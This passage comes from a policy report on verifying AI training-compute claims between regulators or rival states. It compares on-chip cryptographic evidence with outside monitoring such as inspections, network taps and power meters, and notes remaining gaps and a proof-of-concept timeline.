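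NVIDIA's communication library also has no stable public format that would let a verifier match the data on a wire to a particular set of gradients. Separately, a prover could try to pass off cheating as a hardware error. GPUs produce a wrong number without reporting a fault about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the example cluster's 216 million GPU-hours would include roughly 2,000 to 22,000 such errors.

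The proposal doesn't yet cover much of current frontier training, including sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, reinforcement learning, training at several sites, and traffic over NVLink. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. A negotiator shouldn't count on that date until someone has proved a complete training step on a small model and measured the resources it requires.

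### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Outside monitoring can make up for some weaknesses of on-chip evidence, but it is better suited to some of the five claims than to others:

| Claim | On-chip evidence | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip is genuine and correctly configured | Quick and detailed, if the keys are safe | Inspectors can count and examine chips, but can't easily check their firmware |
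| The chips are bound together | Certificates and encrypted links can exclude hidden chips, unless the prover steals a key | Guards, cable inspections and taps can find hidden connections without relying on the chips' keys |
| They ran the stated training | Certificates identify the exact code, data and weights, but approved code can hide other work | Re-running samples tests what the code did; taps can confirm that the samples match the real traffic |
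| The compute adds up | Chip numbers and running times give a maximum; current chips don't sign a count of operations | Power meters give a rough independent total; internal taps could count training steps |
| Nothing is missing | Unlisted chips send no evidence | Better within a guarded site; no evidence about sites without monitors |

A regulator that trusts the chip-maker and can punish lies should start with on-chip evidence, because it is cheaper and much of it is available now. Rival states should rely mainly on guarded sites and outside monitoring, and use the chips' signed reports as an additional check. Collecting both kinds of evidence is worthwhile even if neither side fully trusts the chips, because a prover who forges a GPU's report must also make the network traffic, power readings and inspectors' count match it.
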